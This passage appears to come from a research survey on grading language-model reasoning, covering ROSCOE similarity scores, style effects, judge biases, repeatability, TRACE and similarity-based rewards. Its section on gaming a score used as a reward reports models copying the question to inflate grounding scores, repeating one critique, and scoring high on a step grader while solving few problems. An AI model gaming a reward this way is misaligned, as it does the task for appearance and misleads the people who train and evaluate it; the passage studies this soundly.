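Models differ in more than layout. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that text-embedding models, after fine-tuning on examples, can identify with very high accuracy which language model wrote a text. This shows that models have recognizable styles, but not how much those styles affect the cosine similarity between two embeddings from an ordinary encoder.

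A direct test of how much style affects the scores would rewrite the same solutions in several styles without changing the reasoning, then compare the change in score with the usual gap between sound and faulty solutions. None of the studies below did this, so their evidence is indirect.

### Thresholds that shift between datasets

ROSCOE's scores shift between datasets even when no language model wrote the chains. The Info-Chain cut-off of about 0.95 that works for detecting repeated steps on EntailmentBank would flag almost every chain in EQASC. Golovneva and colleagues found the same pattern for other scores and other planted errors. The middle half of the scores for altered chains hardly overlapped with the middle half for unaltered chains within one dataset, but these ranges did overlap across datasets because both the averages and the spreads changed. The older metrics' scores also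 shifted between datasets.

The drift can't be attributed to style alone, because these datasets also differ in subject. MATH has worked equations, while EQASC has loosely related facts. But the drift shows that a score of 0.95 has no fixed meaning, and a new model that writes solutions differently could shift the scores in the same way.

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025), a study of medical reasoning, allows a comparison of the two kinds of shift. It applied Faithfulness-Step to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on worked medical answers, and a version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The table shows these scores alongside accuracy on the same four benchmarks.

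| Benchmark | Faithfulness-Step, base | Faithfulness-Step, fine-tuned | Faithfulness-Step, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 55.5% | 64.0% |
| MedQA | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.778 | 62.6% | 71.6% |
| PubMedQA | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.842 | 71.2% | 78.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 59.1% | 68.3% |

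The three versions score within 0.002 of each other on any one benchmark, while each version's scores differ by about 0.10 between benchmarks. Scores may be highest on PubMedQA because its questions come with a research abstract, which gives each step more sentences to match.

### Similar scores for models of different accuracy

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* treats the nearly identical scores as a sign that ROSCOE is unreliable. Info-Step scores also varied by no more than 0.002 on each benchmark. These differences are smaller than the variation of about 0.01 that Golovneva and colleagues saw in embedding-based scores when they did not fix the random seed.

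The accuracy gap depends on which model the third ROSCOE column describes. The study labels it "RL-ed", a term it uses elsewhere both for reinforcement learning alone and for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If the column describes the combined training, the last two versions differ in accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on the four benchmarks. If it describes reinforcement learning alone, the study reports that the fine-tuned version leads by 4.6 points across five benchmarks, although the averages printed beside that figure don't match it. Either way, Faithfulness-Step does not distinguish models whose accuracy differs by several points.

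This may be a correct result, because Faithfulness-Step measures closeness to the question, and a model can improve at medicine without staying any closer to it. In one case from the study, a patient has hearing loss after chemotherapy. Both versions link the symptoms to the treatment, but one picks the wrong drug, carboplatin, and gives it the wrong mechanism, while the other correctly picks cisplatin. The two chains differ in medical knowledge but could be equally well grounded in the question.

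The same argument would count against the study's own measure of reasoning quality, an information gain score. This score averaged 2.347 for the fine-tuned version and 2.348 after reinforcement learning, while average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. An average also doesn't show whether a metric distinguishes a good chain from a bad one on the same question.

The study is weak evidence that ROSCOE's scores treat different styles unfairly, because all three versions started from the same model. GPT-4o also divided each response into steps during the evaluation, and if ROSCOE scored those steps, some differences in layout would have been removed before scoring. The results do show that two of ROSCOE's grounding scores are poor guides to medical accuracy.

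In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five open models from different developers, with 7 to 10 billion parameters, answer 11,528 questions from Reddit. They measured how closely the answers resembled people's replies to the same question. As a baseline, they paired each question with a model's answer to a different question. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

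Krishnappa and colleagues found that cosine similarity separated real answers from mismatched ones with an effect size (d) of about 2, but the gap between any two models was below 0.1. BERTScore precision produced gaps of up to 0.63 between models, mostly because their answers differed in length. All the models were told to stay under 50 words, but their average answer lengths ranged from 12 to 33 words. Controlling for length reduced the largest gap to 0.09.

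This is the clearest example of a style difference that looks like a difference in quality. It may apply to ROSCOE's Faithfulness-Token, which matches tokens the way BERTScore's precision does. However, the answers were short opinions, not reasoning chains, and the five models may have been about equally good, since three language-model judges also separated them only weakly.

### Disagreement with preferences and judges

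Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, applied ROSCOE to answers by many different models. They used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. They trained a program to predict people's preferences from ROSCOE's scores, then estimated how much each score contributed to the predictions.

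Li and colleagues, who had used ROSCOE on mixed output, concluded that the scores were noisy, depended on a step-by-step format and were "highly sensitive to rationale style". Xia and colleagues made a similar criticism. Li and colleagues based their conclusion on plots comparing preferred and rejected answers. They did not test the effect of changing an answer's style while keeping its content, so the plots can't show whether a weak match is due to style or something else.

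A grounding score could work as intended and still predict people's votes poorly. One reason is that people were voting on something ROSCOE doesn't measure. When Li and colleagues switched to language models as judges, the best predictors of preference were correctness, plausibility and completeness. ROSCOE has no reference-free score for correctness.

The results also varied by judge. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against an answer in the analysis based on GPT-4o's ratings, but in its favour in those based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model OLMo. Li and colleagues warn that such judges can make factual errors, change their scores between runs and have their own stylistic preferences.

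A language-model judge and an embedding metric disagreed even more in Lucau and Voicu (2026), *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* Six models each wrote five explanations for each of 15 Romanian law proposals, 450 in all. Lucau and Voicu compared each explanation with the official one, using the cosine between their sentence embeddings and the judge's rating of closeness from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings had a correlation of −0.04 with the cosine and 0.42 with ROUGE-1.

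| Model | Average cosine | Judge's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 0.792 | 4.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.783 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.763 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 3.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.758 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.735 | 4.63 |

Cosine similarity ranks GPT-5-chat first and GPT-5-mini last, while the judge rates them equally. At least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to how these models compare, but the correlation alone can't show which. The judge never gave a rating below 3, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. Its ratings also correlated with length (0.56). The three models it preferred wrote 5,500 to 8,600 characters on average, compared with about 3,000 for the others, so it may have rewarded long answers.

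The cosine may have been computed on only the opening of each document, because the official explanations were 2,000 to 35,000 characters long and sentence encoders generally cut off long input. The correlation also pools six models and covers only 15 laws. The result is evidence against using one cosine to compare long documents by different models, but it is weaker evidence against ROSCOE, which mostly compares single steps.

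### Results for each model in the MarODE study

If ROSCOE failed mainly because models write differently, it should do well on chains from a single model and worse on chains from a mixture of models. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026), which introduced MarODE, allows a rough check because it reports Somers' D on planted errors separately for each of the five models that wrote its chains.

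| Chains | ROSCOE, alignment family | ROSCOE, similarity family | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five models | 0.105 to 0.119 | 0.124 to 0.130 | 0.027 to 0.044 |
| Each dataset and number of worked examples | 0.098 to 0.128 | 0.115 to 0.139 | 0.014 to 0.052 |

ROSCOE's values were low but almost the same for every model. The second row appears to pool the five models. If so, mixing them did not noticeably lower the values, which is evidence against the idea that style is ROSCOE's main problem.

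The check is weak because the setup left little room for the models' styles to differ. Three of the five models belong to the DeepSeek family, and all five had to follow the same structured format and were given worked examples to imitate. The values are also so close to zero that mixing solutions from different models could have reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Long traces from reasoning models

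Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, and these traces are longer than the chains ROSCOE was designed for. Feng, Kempe and colleagues note in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) that models such as DeepSeek R1 often produce tens of thousands of tokens. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that traces by QwQ and Qwen3 routinely have 50 to 70 steps, even after it merged pieces shorter than 12 words with the step before. A 60-step trace has 1,770 pairs of steps, so a contradiction check that wrongly flags 1% of pairs would report about 18 contradictions, on average, in a flawless trace.

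A reasoning model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. ROSCOE cannot mark a step as withdrawn, so an abandoned attempt counts as much as the final argument. Many of the contradictions it detects would therefore be real ones that the model had already resolved. Its scores for hallucination, redundancy and self-consistency all depend on the worst step or pair of steps, which could easily be in an abandoned attempt.

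Abandoned attempts carry information about the quality of a reasoning trace. Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of its steps, with failed attempts marked. Among traces for the same question, those with a smaller share of steps in failed attempts tended to be more accurate. This held for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Calculating this share requires knowing which steps the model gave up on, and similarity between steps doesn't show that.

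The same behaviour can also relate differently to accuracy in different models. Feng and colleagues measured how much of each trace was review, such as checking or restating earlier work. More review was associated with lower accuracy for most models, but with higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics. A repetition score that penalized rechecking would therefore tend to favour the better traces for most of the models, but the worse ones for Claude on mathematics.

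Before scoring a trace, researchers have to decide where its steps begin and end. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers split at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that few have tested whether this is a good rule. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a trace's format depends heavily on the model's training examples, so the same rule can produce large steps for one model and small ones for another.

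*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied the same blank-line rule to four models and had to exclude 0.0% to 14.0% of each model's steps. An earlier study with a different rule excluded none of its 1,474 steps.

Splitting at blank lines can also separate an explanation from its equation, as *StepWiser* (2025) describes. The explanation is likely to share words with the problem, while the equation may share almost none. Faithfulness-Step would therefore give them one high value and one low one, whereas combining them into a single step could give a value close to the higher one. *StepWiser* trains models to mark their own step boundaries, which produces fewer, more complete steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) instead uses phrases that often open a step to make boundaries more consistent across models.

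Scores that embed the whole chain may instead miss most of a long trace. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned ROSCOE's encoder with a maximum input of 512 tokens, about 5% of a 10,000-token trace. If the software cuts off anything longer, Info-Chain compares the problem with only the opening of the trace, where the model may still be restating the question. A later mistake could not affect the score.

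### Possible remedies

One remedy is to calibrate the scores for each model. Suppose model A restates every question and model B does not, and this raises the scores of A's chains by 0.06 regardless of their quality.

| Chain | Raw score | Score minus the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| A, bad | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| B, good | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| B, bad | 0.80 | −0.02 |

A's bad chain has a higher raw score than B's good one, so the AUC is 0.75. Calibrating the scores by subtracting each model's average makes individual chains easier to compare and raises the AUC to 1. But it also gives both models an average of exactly 0, so the calibrated scores can't be used to compare the models, even if nine in ten of A's chains were good and only one in ten of B's.

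To compare models, researchers would need labelled chains from each one to learn what a given score means for that model. Work on machine translation suggests that this matters. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) found that the relation between automatic scores and human ratings differs from one translation system to another. For example, the metric XCOMET underrated the system Lan-BridgeMT. Golovneva and colleagues recognized the need to calibrate ROSCOE for each dataset, but neither they nor the later studies tested calibration by model, which would require new labels for every new model.

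An easier correction, based on the mismatched answers in *RECOM*, is to score each chain against the wrong problem as well as the right one and use the difference. This would remove effects that don't depend on the problem, such as general wording, but not the advantage of restating the question, which raises similarity only to the right problem. The correction also didn't help cosine similarity rank the five models in *RECOM*.

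Another remedy is to have a language model rewrite all the chains in a common format. This could remove headings, numbering and restatements, and make the steps similar in size. But the rewriting model might correct an error or introduce one. *Reasoning Jury* warns that even a model asked only to mark the steps may alter the text, and that it can place the step boundaries differently from one run to the next. Traces of the original model's style may also survive the rewrite. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers could still identify the model behind a text after paraphrasing or translation.

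Rewriting has been only partly tested. In the geolocation study by Talreja and colleagues, the embedding method compared short key points instead of the original steps, and its scores agreed fairly well with human grades. But they did not compare scores from the original steps with those grades, so the benefit of rewriting is unknown.

The simplest remedy is to compare chains only when the same model wrote them. Feng and colleagues did this with their own measures because they found that stylistic features differed between models and would bias a direct comparison. They calculated correlations within each model, subtracted the average for each question, and looked for patterns that recurred across all ten models.

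Comparing only solutions from the same model avoids differences in style between models, and it suits tasks such as choosing the best of several solutions. It can't show which of two models reasons better, and it doesn't help detect errors that barely change an embedding. Prasad and colleagues got only a small gain when they used ROSCOE's embedding scores to choose among one model's solutions to GSM8K problems.

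## Reliability, cost and present use of the two kinds of grader

Language models find errors in mathematical solutions far better than the similarity scores that researchers have tested against them. But they have biases, their verdicts can change from run to run, and they need more computation.

### Judges swayed by a reasoning chain

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models judge whether answers were correct, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning chain. The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. All figures are percentages of the 500 answers.

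| Judge | Accepted, answer alone | Accepted, with chain | Wrong but accepted, with chain | Correct but rejected, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.4 | 79.0 | 57.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | 18.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 10.2 |

When shown the reasoning chain, Qwen3-8B accepted about 86% of the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only about 8% of them, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones. Seeing chains written by DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge, including the stronger ones, accept more answers.

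On an easy dataset, a judge can agree closely with the answer key while accepting most of the wrong answers. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct, giving Qwen3-8B the reasoning chains raised its agreement with the key from 75.2% to 94.6%. With the chains, however, it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have given 94% agreement.

Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into each chain, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With the sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers were the same. With the sentences at the end, the rates fell only to 86.0% and 39.2%. This is a test of coherence, since the added sentences are fluent, although Tu and colleagues describe it as a test of fluency. Making the sentences false had no consistent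 further effect.

The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and they judged the final answer rather than the steps. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well they would find an error if asked to.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and guessing is right half the time. They ran each model with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning off, they also tried aids such as worked examples, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a rubric. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy and how much computation it used relative to the plain prompt.

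| Method | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average, with easy chat | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning before judging helped most on the reasoning tasks, where it raised accuracy by 19 points for about 2.5 times the computation. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned first. The judge that Nandi and colleagues compared with ROSCOE was also small and had to give scores without an explanation.

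Jayarao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than measuring time. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, so reasoning may increase the delay by more than it increases the computation.

### Order, length and self-preference

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict after a change that should not matter. When they swapped the order of two responses to a reasoning task, it kept 76.4% of its verdicts without reasoning and 96.4% with it. When another model made the worse response longer, the corresponding figures were 88.3% and 95.1% on reasoning tasks, but only 59.5% and 71.9% on hard chat. Attributing a response to "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert" had less effect, and the figures averaged 91.2% and 93.2% across all tasks.

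The order in which chains are presented doesn't affect a grader that scores them one at a time, but their length still can. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that judges give longer responses higher scores even when the extra text adds no substance. Length also affects similarity scores.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores two ways to reduce it, through the style of the responses and the data used in the judge's later training. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another model's can also bias the verdict.

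Tu and colleagues found little sign of self-preference when judges could see the chains. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them right after writing them, and 61.7% as a separate judge. Two larger Qwen3 models accepted 62.6% and 65.1% of the same answers. All three belong to one family, though, so they may share the same preferences.

*BiasScope* (2026) describes a "fallacy-oversight bias", in which a judge looks only at whether the conclusion is right and overlooks fallacies in the reasoning. This may be the most relevant bias for grading reasoning, because such a judge would miss the flawed solutions with correct answers that step-by-step grading is meant to find.

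### Repeatability

A similarity score gives the same result on every run if the encoder, settings and random seed stay fixed. Language-model judges usually use some random sampling, and how much their scores vary depends on the task.

- In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual lists, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored the same answers five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, and no model's average moved by more than 0.0017.
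- In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of them, but one output's scores differed by 25 points. The judge picked the same best version or versions in all three runs for only 41% of the tables.
- In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on the conversations of MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases.

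Random variation largely cancels out in an average over thousands of answers, but it can change which of two chains a grader chooses. It may also be larger for judgements about reasoning. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) graded records of AI agents at work and found that scores for efficiency and tool choice were very stable, while those for logical consistency and plan quality varied more.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people. A similarity metric can likewise give a wrong solution the same high score every time.

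### TRACE: scoring the parts of an argument

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) proposes a grader that uses a small classifier instead of similarity or a large judge. The classifier labels each sentence of a chain with any of eight roles. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument: claim, evidence, warrant (the link from evidence to claim), backing, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, describe a reasoner checking its own work.

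The score combines two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V, or state validity, compares each sentence's labels with a list of approved combinations and averages the best matches. A match is the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels in the two sets. A sentence labelled "claim" scores 1, while one labelled "qualifier" and "claim" scores 1/2. C, or transition coherence, depends on how the roles follow one another:

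C = ½ [ (good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1 ]

TRACE treats a move from evidence to a claim as good and a move from one qualifier to another as bad. If the classifier labelled "3 × 12 = 38 pencils in all" as evidence and "38 − 6 = 32 pencils left" as a claim, V and C would both be 1. The faulty solution would get a perfect score because TRACE doesn't check whether a statement is true.

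Kim and Yang computed TRACE for 26,320 reasoning chains by seven models on 39 benchmarks. A model's average TRACE score on a benchmark correlated at 0.741 with its accuracy there. Because this correlation is between averages, it may largely reflect that models hesitate more on hard benchmarks. The difference in TRACE score between individual correct and incorrect answers was small, at 0.04 to 0.07 depending on the subject. Kim and Yang also chose the lists of good and bad transitions that gave the highest correlation with benchmark accuracy, which probably inflates the 0.741 figure.

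TRACE correctly predicted which of two responses GPT-4.1 would prefer for 64% of mathematical questions, 56% of coding questions and 50% of creative writing tasks, where guessing would give about 50%. The classifier had an average F1 of 0.67 against labels by three researchers.

### Cost, access and readability

Kim and Yang also compared the time and memory used by TRACE and a judge with 7 billion parameters. On one A100 graphics processor, TRACE took about 2 seconds per chain and less than 2 GB of memory, while the judge took about 4 seconds and 16 GB. TRACE also ran without a graphics processor, in about 10 seconds. Like similarity scores, TRACE runs a small model over each sentence, so these figures give a rough idea of how such scores compare with a judge, although TRACE isn't one itself. A larger judge that writes a long analysis would need much more time and memory.

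*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes a system that ends a model's reasoning when new steps become redundant. Detecting redundancy took about 21 milliseconds per question with embeddings, compared with about 93 with inference models. Embeddings can be faster partly because an encoder processes each sentence once, while an inference model processes each pair of sentences. For a chain of ten steps and a source of five sentences, ROSCOE's embedding scores need 15 sentence embeddings, but its two contradiction scores need 95 comparisons. Running all of ROSCOE therefore loses much of the time saved by using embeddings.

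A model-based grader can be an open model. Trained step graders often are, and so are judges such as gpt-oss-120b. The provider of a private model can change or withdraw the version that produced a published score, but anyone can keep a copy of ROSCOE's encoder.

A judge can explain its score in words, though it sometimes rejects a proof for the wrong reason. An alignment value can identify a badly matched step but not what is wrong with it, and is hard to interpret. *OncoReason* (2025) used embeddings to assess explanations for 25,000 patient records and took an average similarity of 0.537 between steps and records as a sign that the explanations were generally well grounded. That average can't show how well grounded they were without a baseline, such as the similarity between an explanation and another patient's record.

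### Gaming a score used as a reward

When a score is used as a training reward, the model learns to do whatever raises it. The easiest way to raise ROSCOE's grounding scores is to copy the question. The correct pencil solution that counts in boxes has two steps and a Faithfulness-Step score of 0.80. If the model first repeats "A box holds 12 pencils", that step scores 1 and raises the mean to 0.87. Copying all three source sentences raises it to 0.92, and a chain that only copies the question scores 1. A separate reward for the right answer would discourage the model from dropping the solution, but adding copied steps would still raise the reward.

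Similarity to a reference is harder to raise in this way, because the model has no access to the reference. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to questions from Italian medical school entrance exams. One reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its explanation and a tutor's, minus a baseline for explanations in general. Other rewards were for giving the correct answer and following the format. In a second version, they replaced the cosine similarity with a score from a language-model judge.

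Three other language models then compared the resulting explanations. The version trained with the cosine had an Elo rating of 1554 and the version trained with the judge 1481, which means the first would win about 60% of direct comparisons. In a related test, their answers were almost equally accurate, at 58.1% and 58.0%. This is evidence that similarity can be a useful reward when a good reference exists, but no people rated the explanations. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could game the reward. They describe the cosine reward as orders of magnitude cheaper than a judge but give no measurements.

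*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example of such gaming. A model was trained to write critiques and rewarded for their similarity to human ones, as measured by a prompted language model. When the reward was based only on recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. When the reward was switched to F1, the model eventually learned to repeat the same critique.

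Trained step graders can also be gamed. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on a step grader's reward could reach scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

When Kim and Yang used TRACE as the only reward, their model's reasoning chains shrank to a claim and a little evidence. After they added a reward for length, the model produced well-structured but irrelevant reasoning. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced both problems. With all three rewards, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.8% to 84.7%, compared with 77.9% without TRACE.

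Other researchers also combine process rewards with checks of the answer. *Stop Summation* (2025) reduces gaming by basing a chain's credit on its lowest-scoring step instead of the sum, so extra good steps can't make up for a bad one. Adding a few problems with known answers improved its results further. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for code that rewards the reasoning only if the program works.

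### ChartQA-X: choosing explanations with ROSCOE

*ChartQA-X* (Hegde, Fazli and Seifi, 2025) used ROSCOE to build a set of explanations for 28,299 questions about charts. Six models that can process images each wrote an explanation of up to four sentences, given the chart, its data table, the question and the correct answer. Hegde and colleagues computed nine of ROSCOE's reference-free scores for each explanation and, for each question, picked the explanation with the highest weighted sum.

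Faithfulness and informativeness had the most weight because the aim was explanations that fit the question and answer. GPT-4o had the highest average total, 0.884, ahead of Qwen2-VL with 0.868. Readers can use the published averages to work out where this 0.017 lead came from.

| Scores | Combined weight | Contribution to GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Four embedding scores | 0.65 | −0.001 |
| Two contradiction scores | 0.20 | +0.017 |
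| Perplexity and grammar | 0.15 | +0.001 |

The embedding scores had almost two-thirds of the weight but contributed nothing to the lead, because they barely differed between the two models. GPT-4o had the lowest average on Faithfulness-Step, the most heavily weighted score. These are averages over all questions, so the embedding scores may have determined some individual choices.

Hegde and colleagues describe the source text for the scores as the instruction and the question, not the chart's data, so an explanation that misread a bar could still look well grounded. They also subtracted the perplexity scores from 1 to make higher scores better, although higher was already better in the ROSCOE formulas they print. Their averages for Perplexity-Step are about 0.99, which is implausibly high for the original score but normal after the subtraction. The selection therefore seems to have slightly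 favoured less fluent text.

Hegde and colleagues had models vote on whether the chosen explanation was correct, rather than relying on ROSCOE. The five models that had not written the explanation voted, and if most voted no, they voted on the next-best one. Five people who checked 100 of these verdicts agreed with 76.

In another check, people preferred a model's explanation to a human-written one in 68 of 100 cases. Three models also answered more chart questions correctly after training on the new dataset. Neither result shows that selecting by ROSCOE score worked well, because Hegde and colleagues didn't compare it with random selection. The main limitation they list is their assumption that ROSCOE's scores reflect what a person would consider.

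### Other uses in 2026

Researchers still use ROSCOE to evaluate reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes CRAFT, a method for improving reasoning chains, and reports that CRAFT's chains beat the originals on four ROSCOE scores in all eight settings. Two of the four scores measure grammar and fluency, so gains on those two are not evidence of better logic.

Several newer systems use step similarity to find repetition. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts the share of steps whose cosine similarity to an earlier step exceeds a threshold. The researchers read 100 traces per dataset and ranked the models by redundancy, and thresholds between 0.7 and 0.85 matched their rankings best. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) describes grouping steps with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and keeping one from each group before another program checks for made-up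 content.

The encoder may need training even for this task. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, an untrained encoder cut reasoning short more often but substantially reduced accuracy, and changing the threshold didn't fix this. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes ROSCOE-type scores as good at finding overt repetition but less suited to finding fluent steps that add little. *CoTJudger* (2026) instead prompts a language model to find redundant steps, with the instruction that a step with a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. Such a grader could recognize a corrected calculation, which a similarity score would probably treat as a repeat.

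Similarity is also still used as a reward. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about medical images. It rewards the model for steps whose embeddings are similar to those of a reference chain, and separately for the right answer.

### Checking steps mechanically

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, advise researchers to check validity mechanically where possible, for example by recomputing arithmetic, testing whether a solution satisfies a puzzle's constraints, running a formal proof through a proof checker, or repeating an agent's tool calls to see whether they give the reported results. They consider a judge with a rubric a fallback that provides weaker evidence.

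A calculator would immediately detect the error in "3 × 12 = 38", but the error barely changes an embedding and a judge might overlook it. A calculator also costs little to run and gives the same result every time, and confident wording doesn't affect that result.

But a mechanical check covers only what someone has put into a form a program can test. In the GSM8K problem about Rory's order, the chain adds the three prices correctly, so a calculator would accept the sum. To notice that the chain ignores the quantities, a grader has to compare the calculation with the meaning of the question.
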